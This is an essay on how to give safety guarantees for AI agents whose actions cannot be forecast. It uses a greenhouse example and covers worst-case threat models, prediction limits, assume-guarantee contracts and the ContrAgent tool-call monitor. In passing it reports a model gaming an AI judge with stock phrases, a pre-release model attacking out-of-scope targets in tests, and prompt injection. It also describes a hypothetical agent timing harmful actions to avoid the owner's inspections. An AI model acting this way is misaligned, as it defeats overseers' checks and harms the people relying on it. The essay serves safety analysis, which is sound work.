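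Suppose a successful attack would cost $100 million at site A and $80 million at site B, and half of all attacks succeed at either site. Attackers prefer A, so analysts put the threat at 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The total risk is 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 80 = $49 million. The defender can spend the whole budget on A, which cuts the success rate there to 10%, or split it between the sites, which cuts both rates to 30%. According to the formula, protecting A leaves a risk of $13 million and splitting leaves about $29 million, so the defender protects A.

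An attacker who sees this will attack B, where the expected loss is 0.5 × 80 = $40 million. If the defender had split the budget, the attacker's best choice would have been A, with an expected loss of $30 million. The formula ranked the two plans in the wrong order because it held the threat fixed while the defences changed.

In SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox describes the two-level models he prefers. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that does best given those responses. The model no longer needs the 0.9 and 0.1 from the example as inputs, but the defender does need to know what the attacker wants and is able to do, which may be just as hard to estimate.

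### Between chance and hostility

An AI agent need not be anyone's enemy. Let h(x) be the harm that action x does, and u(x) how well it serves the agent's objective. Then

- chance does the *average* of h(x) over the actions or events that might occur;
- an indifferent optimizer does h(x) for whichever x makes u(x) largest;
- an enemy does the *largest* possible h(x).

The more closely u and h align, the closer an indifferent optimizer comes to doing as much harm as an enemy. In the linear case, the harm from a step of a given length is proportional to the cosine of the angle between u and h, which is 1 for an enemy. If the objective is unrelated to the harm, the cosine is typically about 1/√d, and the agent does roughly as much damage as random noise of the same size. But with d = 150,528, a cosine of only 0.1 makes the agent about 39 times as harmful as noise.

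There is reason to expect an agent's objective to push against some of its safety limits, because designers put limits where they expect that pressure. Suppose a greenhouse has 400 small settings (blinds, fans, misting nozzles), each of which moves the temperature up or down by 0.05 °C. If they drift independently, the total effect is typically 0.05 × √400 = 1 °C. On a cold night, an agent trying to warm the greenhouse sets all 400 to add heat and raises the temperature by 20 °C. The agent isn't hostile, but if the settings stay that way until a warm evening, the estimate that assumed independence is too low by a factor of 20.

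In one real case, developers rewarded Qwen-AgentWorld during training partly according to an AI judge's scores, and the model learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions. These phrases raised the score without improving the predictions. The model had no hostile intent, but training had still selected the text for its effect on the judge. The optimizer's curse is a milder version of this problem, in which the search selects errors that already existed.

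Agents can also have an attacker's skills without an attacker's goals. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which a pre-release version of the model, with its cyber safeguards off, completed an unrequested simulated attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs. An agent that reads e-mails or web pages may also follow instructions that an attacker has planted there, and so serve the attacker's goals even if it has no hostile goals itself.

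So a capable agent can fall almost anywhere on this scale, and its place may change with the task. Designers don't need to know that place if they have a guarantee against an enemy. Such a guarantee limits the largest h(x), which is the most harm any choice can cause, so it holds for every objective, including ones the designers have misjudged.

### What protection against the worst case costs

Sometimes this protection takes few extra resources. A keyed code needs little more than a secret key and a few extra bytes, and tolerating one computer that sends false messages takes four computers, one more than tolerating a crash. But in the greenhouse, allowing for insulated walls cut the safe heater power by nine tenths, so the plants may freeze in winter.

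Designers also have to decide which opponents to include. In 1978, Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol, assuming that an intruder could read, change and forge messages on every communication path. They called this view extreme but "the only safe one". Seventeen years later, Gavin Lowe found an attack on the protocol. Alice starts a conversation with Charlie, a legitimate but dishonest user, who relays her messages to Bob while posing as her. Anderson and Needham compare this to playing postal chess against two grandmasters by passing each one's moves to the other. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, points out that the original paper assumed an intruder who controls the network but isn't one of its users. Lowe's attack was therefore outside the stated assumptions.

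A designer who focuses on a brilliant opponent may also overlook ordinary mistakes. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1994) surveyed failures in retail banking and found that most frauds came from errors in implementation and management, while designers had prepared for technical attacks such as codebreaking.

It seems reasonable to assume the worst only about what the agent can influence. The greenhouse owner can do so for the vents and lamps, which the agent can reach, and keep using weather records for the outdoor temperature, which it can't. But the agent can still choose when to act, so the owner needs to estimate from the records how likely a dangerously warm evening is during the whole time the agent could wait, rather than on a random evening. If one evening in a hundred is dangerously warm, an accident on a random evening coincides with the heat 1% of the time. An agent that can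 wait up to a year has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.99³⁶⁵) of getting at least one such evening, if they occur independently.

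## How far can the actions of a more capable agent be predicted?

A guarantee against the worst case can require a strict limit. If the greenhouse agent might insulate the walls, the safe heater power falls from 3,000 W to 300 W. The owner could allow more if they knew that the agent would leave the walls alone, but that requires forecasting the agent's choices. An agent that is better than its owner at finding ways to save heat is hard to forecast, even if it does nothing at random.

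### Knowing who will win but not how

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. When he tried a similar story, the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a much cleverer character would do.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an article from the online reference work Arbital, describes how someone thinking about a sufficiently intelligent program becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their final outcome. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Deep Blue's programmers didn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted all its moves, though they did know that it would try to win.

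Chess ratings show how far apart the two kinds of prediction can be. In the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Now suppose the weaker player guesses the stronger player's next move correctly 40% of the time. If the guesses are independent, the chance of naming all the moves in a 40-move game is 0.4^40, less than one in 10^15. With a lead of 800 points the expected score rises to 0.99, and the guesses are unlikely to get any better.

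In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. Because your friend knows the way and wants you to catch the flight, you can predict that you will arrive, even though you can't predict a single turn.

Uncertainty about a more capable agent differs from uncertainty about a random process. *Vingean uncertainty* describes an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random according to the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs, but you should expect Deep Blue to play far better. If you give a total of 10% on every turn to moves that look like blunders, RandomBlue has only a 1.5% chance of getting through 40 moves without playing one, and most of those it plays really are blunders.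 If Deep Blue plays such a move, it has probably found something you missed. Some commentators, for example, first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake.

When a capable agent does something surprising, the observer's understanding of the situation may well be incomplete. A proof that relies on the same understanding then deserves less trust.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) treats unpredictability as a formal impossibility result. One exception is running a copy of the agent. A second copy of a chess program, given the same position and random numbers, makes the same moves as the first, so even someone who plays chess badly can use it to predict them. Developers do something similar when they test an AI system in a simulated environment before using it. But such a test predicts only what the agent will do in the situations the testers set up, and only if the simulation is close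 enough to the real environment that the agent behaves the same way in both.

### What a known goal leaves open

Someone playing chess against Deep Blue cares only about the result, so the prediction that Deep Blue will win covers everything that matters to them. A passenger on the way to the airport may also care whether the driver breaks the speed limit. The passenger can be confident of arriving on time without knowing this, and a driver in a hurry has a reason to speed.

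Many safety limits, like speed limits, restrict how an agent pursues its objective. The owner of a greenhouse run by an agent knows the agent's objective, so they can predict that the plants will be at about 20 °C and the heating bill will be low. But whether the air could pass 40 °C depends on how the agent lowers the bill, which the owner knows little about. As the agent becomes more capable, the owner can be more confident that the bill will be low but is less able to predict how the agent will lower it.

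The owner can still predict something about the method. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of an alien machine with superconducting cables. An engineer could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the machine is for, because an efficient supply of energy helps with many different goals. The greenhouse owner can likewise predict that an agent trying to cut a heating bill will look for ways to keep heat in. This is a good reason to watch the vents, but the owner still can't tell whether the agent will use crates, plastic sheeting or a method the owner has never heard of.

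### Can anyone predict what an agent will discover?

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By "historicism" Popper meant theories, such as Marx's, that claim to find laws of historical development and to predict the next stages from them. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the five steps of the argument from Popper's preface:

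1. The growth of human knowledge has a strong influence on history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we can't predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for predicting history.
5. Therefore historicism has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

To apply this to an agent, replace history with the agent's behaviour and human knowledge with whatever the agent will find out.

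Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) gives the example of antibiotics, whose discovery had an enormous effect on history. McDonough uses Malthus to show how the third step follows from the first two. Malthus predicted mass starvation from population growth and limited resources, but could not foresee what people would later learn about producing food. The greenhouse owner makes a similar mistake by calculating that a 3 kW heater can't keep the plants at 20 °C on a freezing night, which is true only until the agent discovers what crates do.

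Popper thought the second premise was convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this in *After Virtue* (1981) with a Stone Age speaker who predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the speaker describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so invents it. Anyone who can predict a radically new idea in enough detail to say what it is already has the idea.

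Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper gets this result from a definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows any of it now. It doesn't follow that any such knowledge will exist, or that nobody can correctly predict what people will come to accept. The article concedes that unforeseen discoveries will very probably keep influencing history, but as a conjecture based on experience, not a result of logic.

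The objection seems correct, but it does little to help the greenhouse owner, who needs to know that the agent will discover nothing dangerous. The owner can't know this if there is a good chance of unforeseen discoveries, whether or not logic guarantees them. People can also predict a discovery in outline, as some did around 1900 when they expected television without knowing how to build it. The owner may likewise expect "a cheaper way to keep the heat in", but can't calculate its effect on the air temperature without knowing what it is.

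The second premise also depends on who is predicting. Popper claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Takács traces this reasoning to Popper's 1950 papers on indeterminism. This limit on self-prediction doesn't rule out prediction by an outsider who knows more. A teacher can often predict what a pupil will discover this term, and even what mistakes the pupil will make. People are in the pupil's position relative to a more capable agent. The agent could in principle predict much of what they will find out, but they can't count on being able to predict what it will find out.

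### Routine, averages and copies

The step from the second premise to the third is weaker than it looks, since some parts of history hardly depend on new knowledge. Popper conceded that his argument rules out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge affects the events in question, and that economists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. Peter Urbach went further in a 1978 paper, *Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?*, and concluded that none of them is.

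Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, thinks people exaggerate how unpredictable humans are. Smartphone data makes it possible to predict where people will be and what they will be doing. The yearly number of suicides in the United States is predictable to within a small margin, even though nobody can predict who will commit suicide tomorrow. Turchin agrees that detailed long-term forecasts fail, which he attributes to mathematical chaos, in which tiny initial differences grow into large ones.

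Turchin is probably right about people, and much of what an AI agent does is routine too. The greenhouse owner could predict most of next week's heater settings from the weather forecast, but a safety guarantee is mainly about the exceptions to this routine behavior.

Averages are also less reliable for AI agents than for people. Suppose 1,000 greenhouses each have an agent with a 1% chance per year of blocking the vents. If the agents act independently, there will usually be between 4 and 16 incidents a year, and an insurer can plan for them. But if all 1,000 are copies of the same model and face the same cold winter, they may all start using crates to block the vents at the same time. The average of ten a year could then come from 99 years with no incidents and one year with a thousand.

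### An agent that acts against the forecast

A forecast can also fail because the agent knows about it. McDonough notes that capitalists could use Marx's work to prevent the revolution he predicted, because it showed them which faults of capitalism to correct.

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), Michael Scriven considered an agent that wants to prove a predictor wrong. The agent has two options, 0 and 1, and when the predictor announces p, it does a = 1 − p. A correct prediction would need p = 1 − p, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help if the agent has the same data and can repeat the predictor's calculation. Scriven concluded that such behaviour is unpredictable in principle, however much the predictor knows and however long it can calculate.

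A year later, David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that Scriven's argument needs both sides to finish their calculations. In the simplest case, the agent calculates for x steps and the predictor for y. The predictor has to work through everything the agent does and then announce the result, so it needs y ≥ x + 1. The agent has to work through everything the predictor does and then do the opposite, so it needs x ≥ y + 1. These conditions can't both hold. For any given agent there may be a predictor with enough time to predict it, and for any given predictor there may be an agent with enough time to defy it, but Scriven's argument wrongly gives both enough time at once.

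On this answer, prediction is still possible in principle, but whoever can calculate more has the advantage. People who try to forecast the actions of a faster and more capable agent are likely to fail if the agent wants to defy their forecasts.

An agent that merely reacts to a forecast is easier to predict. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it, if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast and stays within bounds. For example, if the greenhouse agent responds to a forecast of p watts by using 3,000 − p watts, a forecast of 1,500 W comes true. An agent determined to be unpredictable can prevent any public forecast from coming true by responding discontinuously, as Scriven's does.

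Whether an agent has reason to defy predictions depends on its situation. Turchin compares judo, where a predictable fighter gets thrown, with dancing, where partners need to be predictable to each other. Most dealings between people are more like dancing. But suppose the owner uses forecasts of the agent's behaviour to decide when to inspect the vents, and removes any crates they find. The agent then saves the most money by stacking crates against the vents on days when the owner expects none. It can do this without spite or much computing power, as long as it can see the inspection plan.

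### Guarantees that need no forecast

A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* observed that a thermostat presents the same puzzle as Kasparov. If it is set to 20 °C, we can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. This doesn't worry the owner, because the thermostat can only switch the heating on or off, and the owner knows both are safe.

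This suggests a guarantee that doesn't rely on forecasts, since one that does is weak even when the forecasts are very good. If the agent makes 100 decisions a day and a forecaster predicts 99.9% of them correctly, the forecaster will be wrong about 37 times a year. Most of those errors will be harmless, but errors are more likely when the agent has found something the forecaster hasn't, such as a new way to keep heat in.

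The alternative is to prove that every available action is safe. Let S be the set of safe states, A the set of the agent's possible actions, and next(s, a) the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. Suppose someone can show that

next(s, a) is in S for every s in S and every a in A

If no single action can take the greenhouse out of S, the set of safe states, then a greenhouse that starts in S stays there after any sequence of actions. With ten actions and 100 steps there are 10^100 possible sequences, and none of them has to be checked individually. The original greenhouse proof works this way, because when the air is at 40 °C, no heater setting can make it warmer.

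This proof doesn't use the agent's reasoning, so it holds even though nobody can predict that reasoning. *Vingean uncertainty* mentions the same technique in research on agents that build their own successors. Such an agent can't know exactly what a more capable successor will do, so it reasons about the successor's specific actions only "inside of quantifiers", with phrases such as "for every action that the successor might take".

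In noughts and crosses, a player who has worked out a good reply to every possible move is guaranteed never to lose, however intelligent the opponent is. *Vingean uncertainty* makes an exception for domains like this, which are extremely simple and sufficiently closed. Being closed matters as much as being simple, because the proof assumes that the opponent only writes one mark in an empty square each turn. It does not cover an opponent who rubs out a mark.

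### Why the list of actions is hard to complete

A complete list of an agent's *outputs* is often easy to describe. An agent that can only send a whole number of watts from 0 to 3,000 has 3,001 possible outputs. An agent that can only write messages of 1,000 characters, using 100 different symbols, has 100^1,000, or 10^2,000, but they can still all be described in one line.

The proof also needs the function *next*, which gives the effect of each output. This function is a simple equation for the heater, but nobody can write it down for messages, because it would have to include what every possible message might persuade a reader to do. For example, a message might persuade a gardener to stack crates against the vents.

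Inventions often use an agent's existing outputs to produce new effects. Rowhammer required no new instruction, only the discovery that an existing one had a further effect. A proof that covered every instruction still left out that effect.

The list of things an agent can do may also grow while the agent works, so a list that was complete on the first day can be out of date by the end of the week. If the greenhouse agent can order supplies, "order an item" is a single entry on the list. But once the agent has ordered a fan heater, it has a new source of heat, and once it has hired a builder, it can change the walls.

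MacIntyre's argument about the wheel shows why it is hard to complete the list in advance. Describing a new method of keeping heat in, in enough detail to calculate its effect, largely amounts to inventing it. A designer who lists methods one by one would therefore have to make every relevant invention before the agent does.

Probabilities don't get around this. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* points out what happens when a forecaster's list lacks something that can really occur. If p(a) is the true probability of action a and q(a) the forecaster's, a standard measure of how badly the forecast fits is

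D = Σ p(a) log (p(a) / q(a))

If the agent might stack crates but the forecaster has given this no probability, then q is zero where p is not, and D is infinite. The forecaster can make D finite by reserving 1% for "something else". But the forecast doesn't include what "something else" would do to the temperature, so nobody can prove that it is safe.

Designers can narrow the gap by having a comparable AI system look for dangerous methods first. Turchin suggests this could work because scientists often make the same discovery at about the same time. For example, three geneticists independently rediscovered Mendel's principles of heredity and published within two months of each other in 1900. Two agents with similar abilities and the same information may likewise find the same methods. But a search that finds forty ways to block a vent may still miss others, and the designers also have to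 trust the searching system to report everything it finds.

Another option is to limit the effects of actions without listing the methods. The 3 kW limit on the wires does this for the heat supply, whatever the agent invents. Heat loss has no useful lower limit, because better insulation can always bring it closer to zero. A guarantee that covered every possible improvement in insulation would therefore allow the heater almost no power.

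## How can a guarantee state what it assumes about its environment?

The greenhouse's guarantee has to assume that the vents leave the heater enough power. Engineers who assemble large systems from many suppliers' parts also need to state such assumptions. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) reports that projects often fail late because nobody fully described the conditions in which a part would have to work, including possible interference through shared resources. The paper's remedy is the *assume-guarantee contract*, which states both what a component guarantees and the assumptions that guarantee depends on.

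### From preconditions to contracts

In the late 1960s, Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare began proving programs correct with statements of the form {A} c {B}, which means that if A is true before program c runs, B is true when it finishes. This works for a program that runs alone and then stops. A heating controller never stops, and people and other machines can interfere while it runs, so it needs the vents to stay clear the whole time.

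In 1981, Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy proposed a rule for programs that exchange messages. Under this rule, a program's guarantee holds for at least one more step as long as the messages so far satisfy its assumption. Around the same time, Cliff Jones developed the *rely-guarantee* method for programs that share variables. Each program has a rely condition, which limits what others may do to the shared variables, and a guarantee condition, which limits what the program itself may do to them. The greenhouse's heat-loss coefficient is like a shared variable. The controller relies on nobody lowering it below 200 W/K, and under Jones's method everyone else, including an agent that moves crates, has to guarantee not to lower it that far.

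In the 1990s, Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport worked out when such statements about parts can be combined into a statement about the whole. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) traces the modern rule for combining contracts to their work.

### What a contract says and when one can replace another

A *behaviour* is one complete history of everything in the model, such as the outdoor temperature, heater power, heat loss and air temperature at every moment of a year. A contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours, where A contains those that satisfy the assumptions and G those that satisfy the promise. If M is the set of behaviours that a component allows, the component meets the contract when every behaviour in both M and A is also in G:

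M ∩ A ⊆ G

For the greenhouse's heating controller, the assumption A is that the heat-loss coefficient is at least 200 W/K, the outdoor temperature is at most 25 °C, there is no other heat source, and the air starts below 40 °C. The guarantee G is that the air never exceeds 40 °C.

Behaviours outside A can't violate the contract, so replacing G with G ∪ ¬A ("G or not A") doesn't change what the contract requires of the component. Engineers call this the *saturated* form of the contract, and the formulas below use it.

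A contract specifies which environments are acceptable, in addition to the implication "if assumption A holds, then guarantee G holds". For example, one contract might assume that the vents are clear and guarantee that the air is below 40 °C. Another might assume nothing and guarantee that the air is below 40 °C or the vents are blocked. The same heating controllers meet both contracts, but an owner who blocks the vents breaks only the first contract's assumption, because the second accepts every environment. Benveniste and colleagues therefore define a contract in general as a set of acceptable components together with a set of acceptable environments.

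One contract *refines* another if its assumptions are no stronger and its guarantees are no weaker. In symbols, (A₂, G₂) refines (A₁, G₁) if A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁. A component that meets (A₂, G₂) can then safely replace one that meets (A₁, G₁).

Suppose a supplier offers a 1,500 W heater that keeps the air below 40 °C even if the heat loss falls to 100 W/K. Its contract assumes less than the original and promises the same. A second supplier offers a 3 kW heater and promises that the air will stay below 35 °C, provided it is no warmer than 20 °C outside. This contract doesn't refine the original, even though its temperature limit is lower, because it doesn't cover a 25 °C evening.

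### Promises about the machine and about the world

A contract can be about the wrong thing. The software engineer Michael Jackson distinguished a *requirement*, which describes what people want to be true in the world, from a *specification*, which describes what the machine does at its boundary with the world. In 1997, Pamela Zave and Jackson wrote the connection as

S, K ⊢ R

which means that the specification S and the knowledge K about the world must together imply the requirement R. In the greenhouse, R is that the plants never get hotter than 40 °C, and S is that the controller never asks the heater for more than 3,000 W. K contains the heat-balance equation and everything it takes for granted about vents, lamps and weather.

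In one of Jackson's examples, an airliner's software should allow reverse thrust only when the plane is moving along the runway. The software can't observe the runway, but it receives pulses from sensors on the wheels. Its specification is therefore to allow reverse thrust when pulses arrive. Under K, the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway. On a wet runway, however, the wheels can slide without turning. The software then meets its specification but keeps the pilots from using the reverse thrust they need. The example simplifies an accident at Warsaw in 1993.

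A proof about the controller's program establishes only S. An agent with crates can make K false while the program still meets S. So it matters that the heating contract above puts the air temperature in G and the state of the vents in A. A contract that promised only "never more than 3,000 W" would be much easier to prove, but it would still hold if the plants died.

### A greenhouse with two contracts

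Suppose the owner hires a gardener to keep the vents clear. To keep the formulas short, let w stand for the conditions on weather, other heat sources and starting temperature, v for clear vents, p for a free path to the vents, and t for air that never passes 40 °C. There are now two contracts:

- The heating controller assumes w and v, and promises t.
- The gardener assumes p, and promises v.

The rule for composing two saturated contracts is

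G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The combined system guarantees everything that its parts guarantee. Its environment has to satisfy the assumptions of both parts, except in behaviours where either part has violated its own guarantee.

This exception takes clear vents off the list of things the outside world has to provide. Any behaviour in which w and p are true is in A, whether the vents are clear or blocked. If they are clear, the assumptions of both contracts hold, so the behaviour is in A₁ ∩ A₂. If they are blocked, the gardener could have reached them and has broken a promise, so the behaviour is in ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂). The outside world therefore has to provide only w and p. The owner gets t because the gardener keeps the vents clear when the path is free, and clear vents together with w keep the air below 40 °C.

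*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) describes the contract this formula produces as the strongest one that a system satisfies whenever each component meets its own. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, proved the formula correct with the proof assistant Coq. Composition also preserves refinement (*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, 2023), so the owner can switch to the 1,500 W heater without rechecking the gardener's contract. In larger systems, removing internal conditions like v by hand is laborious, and *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) treats their removal as the central problem in computing with contracts automatically.

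### The agent takes over from the gardener

Now the owner dismisses the gardener and gives the agent that job too. The algebra stays the same, but the agent has to meet the gardener's contract, so the vents must be clear in every behaviour it allows in which the path is free. An agent that can stack crates doesn't meet this contract, because it allows a behaviour in which the path is free and the vents are blocked. The owner can therefore no longer use the composition formula to conclude anything about the air.

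One could define M more narrowly, as the behaviours that this particular agent will actually produce. The agent might then meet the contract, because it might never touch the crates. But proving this would require a forecast that people can't reliably make about a more capable agent.

Keeping the gardener and restricting the agent's job to the heater is not enough, because the agent can still leave its crates on the path. Kastenbaum and colleagues point out that each component is part of the other's environment. The gardener's assumption of a free path is therefore partly an assumption about the agent. The heating contract specifies only a temperature, so it does not rule out blocking the path. It also needs a guarantee in Jones's sense, that no action of the agent blocks the path or lowers the heat loss.

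I think this is where contracts are most useful for capable agents.

 

Writing the two contracts side by side shows, before anyone moves a crate, which promise is missing and who would have to make it. To secure that promise, someone still has to restrict what the agent can do or require it to attach to each action a proof that the contract permits the action.

### When two components rely on each other

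Suppose motors with plastic gears open the vents automatically, and the gears warp if the air gets hotter than 40 °C. The heating controller keeps the air cool as long as the vents are open, and the motors keep the vents open as long as the air is cool. Each contract assumes what the other guarantees, so the reasoning looks circular.

The argument is sound if each promise outlasts its assumption by a step, as in Misra and Chandy's rule:

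- If the vents have been open up to minute n, the air is below 40 °C up to minute n + 1.
- If the air has been below 40 °C up to minute n, the vents are open up to minute n + 1.

If the air is cool and the vents are open in minute 0, the same is true in minute 1, and therefore in every later minute.

Without the extra step, the argument fails. Suppose the contracts are only "if the vents are always open, the air is always cool" and "if the air is always cool, the vents are always open". A greenhouse with its vents jammed shut and its air at 50 °C satisfies both, because neither assumption is true. The composition formula avoids this mistake. Here G₁ ∩ G₂ contains the behaviours in which both conditions hold or both fail, and A contains every behaviour except those in which both fail. A therefore requires the outside world to rule out the failure that worries the owner.

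*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) describes two programs that each hold a number, initially 0, and repeatedly copy the other's number. Both satisfy "if the other number stays 0, mine stays 0", and both numbers do stay 0. Both also satisfy "if the other number eventually becomes 1, mine eventually becomes 1", but neither number ever becomes 1. The numbers stay 0 because a promise that something will *never* happen can be broken only at a definite moment, and neither program can break it first. There is no such moment for a promise that something will *eventually* happen, so each program can wait for the other forever.

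*A theory of synchronous relational interfaces* allows feedback only if a component's contract doesn't depend on the current values of the inputs being connected, though it may depend on past ones. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) shows that a weak notion of meeting a contract is enough for components connected in a chain, and gives a counterexample where it fails for components connected in a loop.

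An agent in the motors' place can be the first to break the circle, because it can block the vents on a night when the air is at 20 °C, whereas the motors' gears warp only after the air has overheated.

### Computing an assumption that nobody wrote down

Designers sometimes discover a missing assumption when they find that no possible system could meet their specification. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) start from such a specification and compute an assumption about the environment under which a system can meet it.

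Their example, simplified from a real hardware design, is a circuit that receives two signals, *request* and *cancel*, and controls a third, *grant*. It has two rules:

- Every request must get a grant at some later step.
- If *cancel* or *grant* is on in one step, *grant* must be off in the next.

No circuit can follow both rules, because the environment might send *cancel* at every step. Several assumptions look as if they would help:

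| Assumption about the environment | Sufficient? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| *Cancel* is never on | Yes | The circuit can ignore the signal altogether |
| *Cancel* is off infinitely often | Yes | Restricts the environment even without any requests |
| *Cancel* is off at the step of each request or later | No | |
| *Cancel* is off at some step after each request | Yes | Applies even if the grant has already come |
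| At some step after each request, *cancel* is off or *grant* is on | Yes | Still applies after the circuit has broken its own rules |

The third assumption is not enough if the circuit must set its output before it receives the inputs for that step. Suppose a request arrives while *cancel* is off. If the circuit grants it in the next step, the environment can send another request in that same step, with *cancel* still off, and then keep *cancel* on forever. The first grant rules out a grant in the following step, and *cancel* rules out all later ones, so the second request is never granted. If the circuit waits instead, the environment can turn *cancel* on at once and leave it on, so the first request is never granted. In both cases the environment satisfies the assumption.

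Chatterjee and colleagues point out that infinitely many sufficient assumptions lie between the third and fourth rows, and that in some cases there is no single weakest one. Their general method treats the problem as a game between system and environment. It first forbids as few of the environment's moves as possible, then selects moves that the environment must make infinitely often if it has infinitely many chances to make them. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The algorithm instead looks for a set from which no move can be removed without making the assumption insufficient.

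The environment must also be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the system does. This excludes assumptions that contradict each other, which would let the system meet any specification without doing anything. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013) also excludes this trivial solution.

Alur and colleagues object that the 2008 method produces an automaton that designers may find hard to understand and that may not fit what they intended. Their tool finds a strategy by which the environment defeats every system, then proposes short formulas that would rule out that strategy. In a circuit much like the one above, it first proposes the assumption that requests must pause from time to time. The environment can still win by leaving the cancelling signal on, so the tool looks for another assumption. The designers can choose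 among the candidates at each round.

A method like this could find that the greenhouse's heat loss must not fall below 200 W/K, if the model lets the environment change heat loss. If the designers had entered 200 W/K as a constant, the game would contain no move that lowers it, and the method would find no missing assumption. People therefore have to supply the variables before the method can find the right condition on them.

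### Contracts for components that learn

A neural network rarely meets a guarantee on every possible input, so some recent work attaches probabilities to contracts. *ScenicProver* (2025) defines the probability that a system satisfies a contract as the probability that a random run satisfies "if A then G". Suppose the vents are blocked in 30% of runs, and the air overheats in 5% of the others. The contract then holds with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 96.5%, although the vents are clear and the air stays cool in only 66.5% of runs. The 30% of runs with blocked vents satisfy the contract vacuously, because the assumption is false. Anyone who quotes such a figure should therefore also say how often the assumption holds.

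*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) uses minimum probabilities in a similar way, for teams of agents that learn by trial and error. Developers can train a smaller team for each subtask and reuse it wherever the same contract appears, which greatly reduces joint training. However, a success rate measured in training still reflects performance only under the conditions that occurred there.

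A contract for a network that interprets camera images or sensor readings would naturally limit the network's error. If a network estimates the air temperature to within 2 °C, a controller can leave a margin of 2 °C. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such contracts, partly because it is generally not feasible to model the complete system faithfully. It also warns that they are not enough if the connection between components loses the meaning of the data. If the network estimates leaf temperature and the controller treats the estimate as air temperature, the greenhouse can overheat even though each component meets its own contract.

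Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply contracts to agents built on large language models. Their system, ContrAgent, checks the agent's *tool calls*, the commands through which it acts on other software. In one of their examples, the contract's assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization data, and its guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. ContrAgent checks calls using fixed rules, without a language model. On four benchmarks, it performed competitively with language-model judges and other safeguards, and each check took a small fraction of the time.

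ContrAgent also distinguishes a failed assumption from a broken promise. It reports one result if the assumption has permanently failed, another if the agent has broken its promise while the assumption could still hold, and a third if neither has happened. When it supervises an agent live, it blocks any call that would permanently violate either the assumption or the promise. This is stricter than the contract, which places no requirements on the agent once the assumption is false.

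In Jackson's terms, though, these contracts describe the boundary of the machine. A rule can limit how many crates the greenhouse agent orders, but whether the crates end up against the vents is a fact about the world, which ContrAgent can consider only if a tool reports it.

### What happens when the assumption is false

A contract is a definite hedged law because it names its conditions, which lets other people check them. Unlike hedged laws in science, it also divides responsibility for keeping those conditions true. But like any definite clause, it guarantees nothing once a condition fails. If the heat loss falls below 200 W/K, for example, a temperature of 41 °C or 55 °C, or even a fire, would not violate the heating contract.

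Designers can soften this by writing several contracts for the same component. With the 3 kW heater and an outdoor temperature of at most 25 °C, the air stays below 40 °C if the heat loss is at least 200 W/K, and below 55 °C if it is at least 100 W/K. The formula for combining two saturated contracts on one component is

C ∧ C′ = (A ∪ A′, G ∩ G′)

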